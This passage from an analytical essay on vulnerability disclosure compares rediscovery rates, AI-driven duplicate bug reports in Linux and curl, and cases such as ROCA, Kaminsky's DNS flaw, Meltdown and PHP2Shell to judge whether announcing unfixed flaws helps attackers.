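The revised Chrome figure is still about eight times the critic's, partly because Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's fuzzers and an outsider found it. They argue that attackers can run fuzzers too, and that a widely available tool makes rediscovery more likely. That seems right for tools that anyone can run on an ordinary computer, but less so for flaws that took more computing power to find than most attackers have.

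More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. By three months, second finders had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. These figures are more informative about the first weeks than about later ones because Herr and colleagues, like Ozment, could see a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public. They therefore missed most of the people who would have taken a year to find the flaw. Someone may still find a flaw that has gone a month without a second report.

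### Why the figures are so far apart

After about three months, the rediscovery rate is below 1% in RAND's data and above 20% in Android's. By the earlier calculation, an announcement that doubled the search effort would add less than one percentage point to the risk for a flaw like those in RAND's data, and about 16 points for one like those in Android.

Much of the gap comes from who is looking. RAND compared one skilled group's secrets with whatever became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, whatever their skill. RAND's researchers suggest that people who want to exploit flaws privately look for different ones, and use different methods, than people who mean to report them. Neither study's method can detect a second finder who also keeps quiet. RAND's researchers wanted to compare the group's stockpile with an adversary's but couldn't get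 the data. The 5.7% is therefore the rate at which secrets become public, and a hostile intelligence service could find them at a higher rate.

Leaks offer a rare look inside a real stockpile of flaws. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released NSA hacking tools that included five serious flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, somebody had already caught one of the five in use and the vendor had fixed it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows how large the whole stockpile was or how typical these five were.

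Rediscovery also depends on how hard a flaw is to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying rewards for flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its researchers duplicated each other on 16.9% of the most severe flaws, 28.1% of those in the next tier and 25.8% of those in the third. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to measure how hard a flaw is to find. Popularity probably matters too. Flashpoint compiled its own list from Microsoft's credits and found one flaw from 2014 with nine separate finders.

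Poor records distort the counts in both directions. OpenSSL's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so this well-known rediscovery is missing from the 3.5%. Other people inflate the count by reporting the same flaw twice under different names to collect two rewards. Flashpoint found one researcher credited with the same flaw through two programmes.

Critics of both studies complained about access to the data. Flashpoint, like Herr and colleagues, objected that nobody could check RAND's results because its data set is secret. Herr and colleagues added that RAND had reliable dates for only about 127 of the exploits, or roughly nine a year, and rejected its conclusion that the rediscovery rate is as low as 6%. RAND's researchers had already warned against applying their figures to dissimilar data. Both results may be roughly right, but for different flaws and different searchers.

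In a presentation that summer, RAND's Lillian Ablon offered two explanations for a low rediscovery rate. One is that flaws are hard to find. If so, an announcement may attract more searchers, but they will need a long time. The other is that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one. If so, an attacker who hears that a program has a flaw may never find that flaw, but may soon find another that works just as well. The owner of a safeguard needs to know how soon an attacker will find any way in, but rediscovery rates measure only how often people find the same one.

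All of these rates may also be too high to use as a baseline. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that their finders may not have been independent, because people who hunt for flaws read about each other's work. They give the example of Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, who published a series of flaws in the malware scanner built into Windows. Anyone following them would have concluded that the scanner was a good place to look for more. If such news led some of the second finders to their flaws, the measured rates already include part of the effect of announcements, and the rate without announcements would be lower. Herr and colleagues do not say how large this effect is.

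### Duplicate reports since AI tools arrived

All of these data predate AI models that can find flaws in large programs, and in the spring of 2026 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to describe something quite different. On a mailing list for open-source security, one developer reported that independent groups using AI models were finding the same flaws while an embargo was still running. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that kernel developers were getting duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. (Greg KH is Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers.)

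A week later Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, reported about one duplicate a day over the previous week, with two duplicates for some flaws. As a small test, he had also asked an AI model on his own machine to look for one class of flaw across all of the kernel's networking code. It found a flaw that somebody had just published, although he had given it no hint.

Later in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private list for security reports "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, he blamed the flood of duplicates on researchers running the same AI tools on the same code. Under the kernel's guide to reporting *security bugs*, finders were to treat any flaw found with AI help as already public. The maintainers revised the guide in November (Pogorelec 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites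 its security bug reporting rules*). Finders should now send the fix and a description of the flaw through the ordinary public process, with no embargo, and send the code that triggers the flaw to the maintainers in private. According to the guide, when a flaw is found with AI help, several researchers tend to find it at once, "often on the same day", so keeping it private "would protect nobody".

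In the kernel discussion, Joshua Peisach objected that such a flaw is public only in theory, because somebody still has to look for it. He argued that publishing it at once draws many people's attention to something few knew about. Tarreau answered that a flaw found by an AI model is "a proof that this issue CAN BE FOUND" by one, and that criminals may have been using it for weeks.

Tarreau's answer has an awkward implication for bare announcements, because saying that an AI model found a flaw gives others a method they can try that afternoon. If a person found the flaw after months of thought, knowing that it exists is little help in finding it. The name of the tool may be a better hint than the name of the faulty component, but it adds little where dozens of people are already running that tool on that code. Peisach's objection is strongest for less popular programs, which attackers could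 scan easily but haven't yet.

The evidence from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, is more mixed. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *ignore the slop* that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that every recent one had involved AI. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that about 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Many more people are therefore finding real flaws in the same code, so we should expect them to find the same flaw more often.

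But different searchers also keep finding different flaws. In May 2026 curl's developers received a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding flaws. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the developers accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, which may have removed most of the flaws Mythos could find. Nobody can tell whether Mythos would have found those flaws too, since they were already gone. Yet halfway through the same release cycle, Stenberg's team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project, so other searchers had evidently found several that the Mythos scan did not report.

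The kernel maintainers' evidence doesn't show what share of reports are duplicates. One duplicate a day would be 20% of reports if the list received five a day, but 2% if it received fifty. No one has repeated the 2017 studies with flaws that AI models found, either. Still, the maintainers read every report, and they changed a long-standing rule because of what they saw. In 2017, about 7% of Chrome's serious flaws and 14% of Android's had a second finder within a month. Those figures are now out of date for flaws that a publicly available AI model can find in popular open-source code, and a 90-day embargo gives other people far more chances to find such a flaw than it did then.

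There are no newer figures for other safeguards. RAND's 5.7% is still the best measurement for a private stockpile, although it dates from when only people and fuzzers were searching. Nobody has a comparable rate for ciphers, which have far fewer flaws to count, even though Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cipher weaknesses in 2026. The kernel's duplicates also come from people with much the same tools. If someone finds a flaw with a model that nobody else can use, it may be months before anyone else finds it. Others become much more likely to find it once a comparable model is available, whether or not anybody has announced the flaw.

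## What happened after well-known flaws were announced without details?

An outsider who has the method a few weeks after an announcement may have rediscovered it, learned it through a leak, or worked it out from the released fix. An announcement can cause rediscovery by prompting people to search for the flaw. It is less to blame for the other two, because a leak requires someone who already knows the details, and anyone can study a released fix even if nobody announced the flaw.

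Six well-known cases from 2004 to 2026 include all three routes, sometimes within the same week.

### Methods rebuilt from hints

On 16 October 2017, a team centred on Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that a software library made by the chip company Infineon had been producing weak RSA keys. Anyone who can factorise such a key into its two secret primes can read the messages or forge the signatures it protects. According to *ROCA*, a page about the flaw by the university's cryptography laboratory, CRoCS, it affected chips made as early as 2012, and Microsoft, Google and others had already released updates. The team gave a rough estimate of how much computing an attack would take, but withheld the method until a conference to give people time to change their keys.

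The cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked out the ROCA attack without waiting for the details to be published. By their account in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), they had the main ideas within a day. Within a week, without working on it full time, they had sent attack software to the team that had discovered the flaw, and it ran faster than the team's own.

Bernstein and Lange started from two hints. The first was a tool that the team had published so that owners could check their keys. Its source code showed that dividing a weak key by a small prime leaves only a few of the possible remainders. Dividing by 11, for example, always leaves 1 or 10, whereas a properly made key can leave any of ten remainders. Bernstein and Lange guessed that the secret primes followed a similar pattern, in which case an attacker would already know a good deal about them. Mathematicians had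 long ago published ways to factorise a number using partial information about its factors. The second hint was the title of the unpublished paper, "The Return of Coppersmith's Attack", which named the relevant family of methods.

The finders also helped by confirming a guess about how the library chose its primes, confirming that the first attack program worked on real keys, and pointing to an older paper that made the second program faster. A criminal could not have counted on this help. It probably saved little time, though, since anyone with a correct guess could confirm it by breaking a key.

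Bernstein and Lange stress that their work was not independent of the team's, and say that the information released was "in fact the critical information in the paper". These two leading experts therefore took a week with excellent hints, and someone who had heard only that certain chips make weak keys would have needed longer.

The tool for detecting weak keys was the most useful part of the announcement for defenders as well as attackers. Estonia had 750,000 identity cards with affected chips, and an organisation that can't tell its weak keys from its good ones has to replace them all or none. The team could have kept the code private and offered only an online checker, but a patient attacker could have worked out the rules by submitting made-up keys. Estonia blocked the affected keys on 3 November, 18 days after the announcement. An attacker as quick as Bernstein and Lange would have had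 a working method for the last 11 of those days. Breaking each key would still have taken computing time, which the team estimated at up to about 100 years on one processor core for a 2048-bit key. The Estonian estimate of the cost was 80,000 euros a card, which Bernstein and Lange thought was thousands of times too high.

Outsiders took much longer to work out how MD5 had been broken. MD5 is a hash function, which condenses any file into a short fingerprint, and people used it to check that nobody had altered a file. That works only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. At a conference in August 2004, the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues showed pairs of different messages with the same MD5 fingerprint, but did not explain how they had found them. Anybody could confirm the result in seconds by running MD5 on both messages in a pair.

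Besides showing that MD5 was broken, the pairs gave analysts clues to the method. Wang's team had built each pair so that small differences between the two messages would cancel out during the calculation, and an analyst could trace how they did. In *Musings on the Wang et al. MD5 Collision*, released that October, Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Gregory Rose followed the differences through the function step by step and worked out the conditions that the messages had to satisfy. In March 2005 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima published a method of his own that found a colliding pair in about eight hours on a notebook computer. Wang's team presented its full method at a conference in May.

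So outsiders had an outline after about two months and a working method in under seven. Just knowing that MD5 had failed can't have helped them much. Another cryptographer, Hans Dobbertin, had found a closely related weakness in 1996, and many specialists had expected a full break ever since, but they had no example to analyze.

### Secrets that got out

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the design of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use it to send people who had typed the right name to a fake site. Kaminsky said he hadn't been looking for a vulnerability, according to *Researcher offers insight into DNS flaw* (Vamosi, 2008).

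In March that year, engineers from the main makers of DNS software met in secret at Microsoft. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, they chose a stopgap that would stop most attacks without revealing exactly what was wrong, and agreed to all release it on 8 July. Kaminsky announced the flaw that day and asked other researchers not to speculate about it publicly until his talk on 6 August.

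On 21 July, thirteen days after the announcement, Halvar Flake, head of the software-analysis company Zynamics, published a guess at the flaw's details. TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs* reported that someone at the security company Matasano posted a confirmation a few hours later. Kaminsky had told Matasano the details in confidence. The company soon deleted the post and apologised, but others had already saved copies.

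Accounts differ on how much Flake had worked out. eWeek described Matasano's post as confirming Flake's speculation. Kristo pher (2008), in *Kaminsky corroborates the DNS vuln. discovered and published by Flake*, gave Flake full credit after Kaminsky spoke about the guess in a webcast. But natron (2008), who had kept a copy of Matasano's post, thought Flake's ideas were close but incomplete and mostly restated known problems. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, a message to a security mailing list, natron credited Matasano with the rest. If natron is right, the most famous example of rediscovery after an announcement was partly a leak.

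Flake also had a lot of information to work from. The announcement named the system, and the fix had been public for 13 days, though the vendors had designed it to reveal little. The announcement itself led a very good analyst to spend time on a 25-year-old protocol that he would presumably have left alone that month.

Flake did not think publishing his guess had done any harm. He doubted the embargo's assumption that criminals would not find the flaw before the talk. "We are not buying anybody time," he wrote (quoted in Nichols 2008, *Major DNS flaw revealed*). Criminals as capable as Flake might well have found the flaw on their own. But publishing the guess made it available to every attacker, and also prompted the confirmation that supplied the missing details. People who ran DNS servers had 13 days to install the fix before the method became public, instead of the 29 Kaminsky had tried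 to give them. Edge (2008) noted that the fix had known shortcomings, so even those who had installed it were not entirely safe.

The leak is easier to separate out with CUPS, which handles printing on most Linux computers. On 23 September 2024, the Italian researcher Simone Margaritelli wrote on the social network X that he had found a way to run commands remotely on any Linux system without a password. He said that others had rated it 9.9 out of 10 for severity and that he would publish everything in less than two weeks, but he did not name the program at fault. His post was hardly past the first step on the six-step scale from silence to full publication, although it included a severity rating and an unusually broad claim about who was at risk.

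Three days later Margaritelli published the details early because his confidential report to the people coordinating the fix had appeared on a criminal forum. The flaws were less serious than his post had led people to expect. An attack could work only if a particular printing service was running and reachable and somebody then printed something.

Many people had spent the three days before the leak guessing at the details. Because the leak revealed them, nobody can tell whether those people would have worked them out, or how long it would have taken. The announcement may still have contributed to the leak. By the time such a post appears, a fair number of developers and coordinators already know the details, and the post makes everybody else in the field want to see them.

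### Learning from the repair

Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, are a useful comparison because nobody announced them in advance. To save time, a processor starts on a program's instructions before it knows whether they are needed or allowed, and the traces of this work can reveal memory that the program isn't allowed to read. A Google researcher reported the problem to the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to keep it secret until 9 January 2018.

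But Linux developers work in public. In the last weeks of 2017, anyone reading their mailing lists could see them rushing through a large change that isolated the operating system's memory from ordinary programs. The change slowed computers, which developers don't normally accept without a good reason. On 26 December an engineer at the chip maker AMD proposed exempting AMD's processors because they don't make a certain kind of speculative access to protected memory, which came close to describing Meltdown. By 2 January bloggers and journalists had worked out the main idea. On 3 January an outside researcher posted evidence of a working attack, and the companies went public the same day, six days earlier than planned.

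Outsiders worked out the flaw about a week after the AMD message, without any announcement. If Intel had announced an unspecified flaw in December, it would be easy to blame that announcement for what followed.

People can now work out a flaw from its fix faster than they used to. In July 2026 the makers of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed a pair of flaws that together let a stranger take over a site. The security company Brandefense estimates that a working attack was public less than six hours after the fix. Searchlight Cyber, whose researchers had found the flaw, says attackers were using it within two days. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and Searchlight Cyber was advertising the head start it had given its customers, so both have a reason to stress the speed. But even by the calendar dates Brandefense gives, the fix came out on 17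 July and the working attack was public the next day.

Once a fix has been released this way, withholding the details protects people for a few hours at most. Announcing that the flaw exists can hardly help attackers who already have the fix, but it may persuade a site's owner to install it that evening.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell case of October 2026 combined all three routes. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it could let an attacker take over a server, and the more serious one was in how PHP handled a request that used up its allotted memory.

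The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Somebody suggested then that an attack might be possible, but nobody found one, and work on a fix kept stalling. The security company Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Another company, Wiz, reported more ways to attack it on 24 August.

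The baseline rediscovery rate was evidently very high that summer, before any news of the flaws got out. Not all of these finders worked entirely independently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model and was taking part in an OpenAI programme, but Wiz found both flaws independently.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a company that supplies hardened versions of open-source software. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says his staff found the issue themselves that night by giving an AI model the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". They received the full details on Saturday and confirmed that some of their findings matched.

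A private tip that named a product led to a rediscovery within hours. This is the closest evidence in the six cases of what an announcement without details can do, and the rediscovery was much faster than any in the older cases.

It is hard to know what the tip contributed, because nobody ran the same prompt a week earlier without it. Lorenc also told the story while defending a decision to break the embargo, and he gave the ease of finding the flaw as one of his reasons. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it took reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz to make the danger clear, so scanning with a powerful model was not always enough. On the other hand, Calif took only 12 days from the start of its audit. Most likely, the tip led Chainguard to run the search that evening instead of another evening, or never. On that reading, it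 increased the number of people searching without making any one search much more likely to succeed, which is enough to help others find a flaw when a search takes one night of computing.

The public learned of the flaws on Tuesday 20 October, when their identification numbers began to circulate online. A forum user who broke the news later said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then accidentally posted a video of its own attack (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The PHP team responded by announcing two critical flaws and bringing the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday.

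Some sites could use the announcement to protect themselves without knowing how the attack worked. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several other sites shut down until they could install the fix.

Chainguard published repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before everyone else, and anyone could then compare them with the old ones. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, calls this the wrong decision, because close to 100 other vendors had been holding back so that nobody would be left exposed by another vendor's head start. Lorenc answered that attacks had already begun and that several security companies had confirmed them by Tuesday night. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that nobody had confirmed any attacks and that the reports showed only people probing and failing.

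The dispute affects when attackers can be said to have had a working attack. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak, and Mowshowitz relays a report from Amazon with the same date. If those attempts used the real flaw, someone hostile had already found it or heard about it from one of the many people who knew, and the public news did not prompt the attempts. If Adermann is right that they were only probes, attackers may have had nothing that worked until the fix came out. In either case, the public announcement did little to help the attackers.

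Many of the leaked hints were also wrong. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, found that the rumours were right about how dangerous the flaw was but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that concerned the other, less serious flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the official notice's preferred stopgap for the worse one. Wrong hints presumably waste attackers' time too, but an attacker whose attempt fails can try something else, while an owner who has switched off the wrong setting may think the system is protected.

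Arghire reported that large-scale attack activity began soon after the release, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that sites had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. Two days after the fix, someone publicly disclosed another critical flaw in PHP. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that the repair for this second flaw was still on its way. The flaw was in the feature that tracks the progress of uploads, which widely repeated advice had told people to switch off. There is no evidence that the rumours led the finder there, but the discovery fits Ablon's point that people who look for one hole may find another.

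### How much of this is chance?

Some of these rediscoveries might have happened anyway. For the DNS flaw, RAND's figure of 5.7% a year gives a rough idea of how likely that was. If discoveries arrive at a steady rate, the chance that outsiders find a given flaw within 13 days is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(13/365) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. Yet Flake published his guess on the thirteenth day.

Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the announcement greatly sped up discovery. If it raised the chance of a discovery within 13 days to 50%, it multiplied the rate of discovery by about 330.

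That figure greatly overstates the announcement's effect. The vendors released their fix on the same day, so Flake could study it, whereas RAND's rate covers flaws that nobody has fixed or mentioned. His guess was also incomplete, by at least one account, and a leak supplied the missing details, while RAND counted only flaws that outsiders had fully found and disclosed.

The size of the increase also depends heavily on the baseline. Among the serious Android flaws that Herr and colleagues counted, about 14% had a second finder within 60 days, or about 3.2% within 13 days. Against that baseline, the same even chance would be about a twentyfold increase. The increase would be larger if the DNS flaw was exceptionally hard to find, but its age is weak evidence of that. The flaw had been in a design from 1983, and at RAND's rate about 23% of flaws would last 25 years.

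The worst problem with this evidence is selection bias. People still talk about Kaminsky's flaw partly because somebody guessed it. If each flaw had a 0.2% chance of being guessed within 13 days by luck alone, that would happen to about one in 480, and at 3.2% to about one in 31. Announcements after which nobody guessed the flaw are rarely remembered, so a list of famous cases includes the failures and omits most of the announcements that passed without incident. All six cases here share this bias, so they are good evidence of how secrets get out but poor evidence of how often that happens.

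### Existence or hints?

| Case | What people were told | What else they could see | Time until outsiders had the method | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | The function is broken | Colliding messages | About 2 months for an outline, under 7 for a working method | Rediscovery from hints |
| DNS | The system and the danger | A fix designed to reveal little | 13 days | Incomplete guess, then a leak |
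| ROCA | The library and the cost of an attack | A checking tool and a paper's title | 1 week | Rediscovery from hints |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Nothing | Changes to Linux and AMD's explanation | About a week after AMD's message | Reading the fix |
| CUPS | All Linux systems, severity 9.9 | Very little | 3 days | Leak |
| PHP2Shell, Chainguard | Something is coming in PHP | The source code | Hours | Rediscovery from a hint |
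| PHP2Shell, the public | Two critical flaws in PHP | A video and early builds of the fix | About a day | Leak and reading the fix |

In none of the six cases did outsiders work out the method just from knowing that a flaw existed. In four of them, hints helped outsiders find all or most of the method: the colliding messages for MD5, the checking tool for ROCA, the named system and its fix for DNS, and the product's name for Chainguard. The fix revealed Meltdown, and a leak revealed CUPS. The CUPS post gave the least detail of the public announcements, and it is also the only one where there is no sign that any outsider worked out the method before the leak.

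The news of a break does have some effect, and the strongest evidence comes from ROCA. In August 2016, fourteen months before the announcement, a paper by a group that included several of the later finders reported that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. Bernstein and Lange think that attackers could have worked out the whole method from that paper. Yet no outsider published an attack in those fourteen months, and Bernstein and Lange themselves had not seen the paper. The news that the keys were broken prompted them to look for the method, and with the help of the hints they worked it out in a week.

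Here, too, the record covers only researchers who wanted credit and leaks that somebody noticed. Bernstein and Lange's best guess is that serious attackers had found the Infineon flaw years earlier and had been using it quietly. They offer no direct evidence, and secret use might not have left any. A criminal or an intelligence service that heard a bare announcement, went looking for the flaw and found it would also have every reason to keep quiet. The count of zero is therefore very weak evidence that no attacker succeeded in secret.

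## Do routine advance notices of unfixed flaws help attackers?

Looking only at famous cases misses most of the announcements after which nothing happened. A few organisations routinely announce unfixed flaws, and their public lists come closest to a full record.

### Project Zero's trial

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives a product's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, unless a fix is less than two weeks away.

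On 29 July 2025 the team began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the maker's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. It would withhold the technical details, any attack code and anything else it thought would materially help someone find the flaw. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find flaws, adopted the same rules. These notices reach only the second step of the six-step scale.

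The aim is to speed up fixes for products built from other companies' parts. A chip company may fix its graphics driver long before phone makers pass the fix on, and the phones remain vulnerable until they do. Google Project Zero could warn the phone makers privately, but it says in an FAQ it still updates (Google Project Zero, 2019) that it declines requests for such warnings by default, because sharing reports under embargo has led to leaks and slower fixes. A public list lets the phone makers see that a flaw exists and ask the chip company about it.

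Willis says the trial will not help attackers, because any moderately complex system has flaws and nobody learns much from hearing that one exists. The team makes the same argument on its question page, where it says that announcing a newly reported flaw in Android's media server "isn't materially useful information for an attacker." In the search model, p is already close to 1, so the news contains almost no information.

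CERT/CC's advice not to tease rests on nearly the opposite view. Neither organisation offers a count. Project Zero's argument about belief is convincing as far as it goes, but CERT/CC is worried about attention, and Willis partly concedes this by predicting that unfixed flaws may attract more public attention early in the trial. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who worked on the 2017 rediscovery study, had "mixed feelings" about the change, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

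How much a product's name narrows an attacker's search depends on the product's size. Some entries in Google Project Zero's 2026 list, *Reporting Transparency*, name only Windows, which is enormous. Others name libhevc, a single video-decoding library that an attacker could scan with an AI model in an evening.

An attacker can also learn from the number of entries about the same code. On 3 November 2026, the list had 44 flaws still inside their deadlines, and 30 of them were in the code that Apple's products use to handle images. Including those that Apple had already fixed, the team had reported 40 flaws in that code in under ten weeks. One entry gives an attacker very little, but 40 suggest that a good team has found a good place to look for more. Ozment found that image-handling libraries had already drawn a similar rush of people looking for flaws in 2004.

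Project Zero also defends publishing full details at the deadline by arguing that turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes substantial work, and that anyone able to do that work could usually find other flaws to use instead. If so, publishing only a product's name should help attackers even less. The argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of the work. Calif, which used an AI model, reported a working attack on PHP 12 days after starting its audit.

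The trial was still running in November 2026. The lists don't record attacks, so they don't settle whether the notices help attackers, but they do show how long attackers have to use the information. The 2026 list had 107 entries, of which 57 were closed and six were past their deadlines. Five of those six were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The median time to a fix was about ten weeks, allowing for the flaws still open.

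The lists hardly measure the benefit either. The column for the date when the first user's device received the fix says "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws. For the other 11, the date is the same day as the fix, so those entries don't measure delays further down the chain. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* gives one example of such a delay. Samsung had a fix for an image-handling flaw on 7 October 2025, and the first phone received it three weeks later.

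### The Zero Day Initiative's list

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), part of the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers of the affected products. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, a maker normally has 120 days to produce a fix. If the maker misses that deadline without a good reason, ZDI publishes a limited account of the flaw with advice on reducing the risk.

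Meanwhile the flaw appears on a public list. Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories* had 697 entries pending in September 2026, each with the maker, the severity, the finder, the date of the report and the deadline. The maker's name narrows an attacker's search very little if the maker is Microsoft, but it effectively identifies the product if the maker has only one main product, such as the network-analysis tool Wireshark.

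Unlike Project Zero, ZDI also publishes severity scores, and the machine-readable version of its list, Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories* (2026), includes the ratings behind each score. An August entry for deepset, which makes software for building AI applications, had a score of 9.8 out of 10, and its ratings showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, without an account and without tricking anyone into clicking something. Project Zero's product names mainly affect r in the search model, the rate at which a searcher succeeds. A severity score mainly affects V, because it shows an attacker which flaws would be worth the most. The ratings also affect r, because an attacker can use them to rule out any part of the program that a stranger on the network can't reach.

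Trend Micro supplies its customers with filters that block attacks on these flaws before the makers have fixed them, so it has a commercial reason to publicise how many unfixed flaws it knows about. The filters could also leak information about the flaws, because a filter has to recognise the attack it blocks, and an attacker who obtained one could study it.

Still, a list this long probably directs attackers less than a single dramatic announcement would. Everyone who follows the list expects it to grow, and few people will interrupt other work because it has gone from 696 entries to 697.

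Outsiders would rediscover some of the flaws even without the list. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, they would find and disclose about 13 of the 697 flaws if all of them stayed unfixed for 120 days. At the three-month rate at which second finders reported serious Android flaws, the number would be about 140. Finding a dozen listed flaws in criminal use would therefore not show that the list had helped anyone.

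### A week's warning or less

Software projects also give notice of important fixes that are almost ready. On 25 October 2022, *Forthcoming OpenSSL Releases* (Koci, 2022) announced that OpenSSL 3.0.7 would come out on the afternoon of 1 November and fix a flaw rated "CRITICAL". According to IT World Canada, OpenSSL had introduced such notices after Heartbleed. This was only the second flaw it had rated critical. TechRadar's *OpenSSL is patching just its second critical security flaw ever* (2022) quotes the project's criteria for the rating, which include flaws that would probably let an attacker run code remotely in common situations.

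People also knew that the flaw affected versions starting with 3 but not the older versions starting with 1. That was a real hint that the fault lay in code that had changed between the two. Vulners (2022) includes a reply from OpenSSL's Mark Cox, who thought it "very highly unlikely" that anyone would find the flaw by combing through the code, because so much had changed in version 3.0 and the project had revealed so little else.

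There is no sign that any outsider worked out the flaw that week, but this is weak evidence that the notice was harmless, because no discovery within a week is the most likely result even if such notices help attackers a great deal. Outsiders have about a 0.1% chance of finding a given flaw in any one week at RAND's rate, and about a 1.7% chance at the rate for serious Android flaws. If the notice had made discovery ten times as fast, those chances would have risen to only about 1% and 16%.

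Help Net Security (2022) reported that OpenSSL also shares details and fixes in advance with makers of operating systems and some other organisations. If someone had produced an attack before 1 November, it would have been hard to tell whether the notice or a leak from one of them had helped the attacker.

The severity rating also turned out to be too high. OpenSSL had lowered it to "HIGH" by the time of the release, as a reader pointed out in the forum thread *OpenSSL 3.0.7 will fix a CRITICAL security vulnerability* (2022). An attacker who had spent the week on the flaw because of its rating would have been working on a less serious flaw than expected.

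Daniel Stenberg was more careful about hints when he gave about a week's notice of a curl release in October 2023. He said the flaw was probably the worst in curl for a long time, but he refused to say which versions it affected, because that information would help people locate the flaw. As a result, curl's users couldn't tell until the release whether their version was safe, whereas OpenSSL's users could spend their week of notice looking only for copies of version 3.

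PHP issued its October 2026 notice as an emergency measure because the flaws had already begun to leak. Slashdot's *PHP Warns It Plans To Release 2 Emergency Patches Imminently* (2026) quotes a report that the fixes were a little over 12 hours away. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the notice gave the release time and a severity of 9.2, and that the PHP team reserved the right to release the fixes sooner if details came out or attacks began. The notice also corrected the leaked post, which had given a severity of 10 and the wrong day.

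By then, people were already trying to build attacks. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed Calif's video for speeding up that work, but found no working attack code among the examples circulating the evening before the release. The official notice can't have added much to what attackers had already seen. It was probably more useful to the people running websites. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the fixed version.

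| Notice | Time before the fix | What it named | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's list | Usually up to about 90 days | Maker and product | Not given |
| ZDI's list | Usually up to about 120 days | Maker | Score and the ratings behind it |
| OpenSSL, 2022 | 7 days | Product and affected versions | "CRITICAL", later lowered |
| curl, 2023 | About a week | Product | Probably the worst in a long time |
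| PHP, 2026 | A little over 12 hours | Product | 9.2 out of 10 |

### Comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones

Nobody appears to have counted how many listed flaws attackers exploited before a fix came out, or compared them with unlisted ones. A researcher could do this by taking every flaw on the public lists from ZDI or Project Zero, finding similar flaws that other people reported without public notice, and checking which of them attackers exploited before a fix came out.

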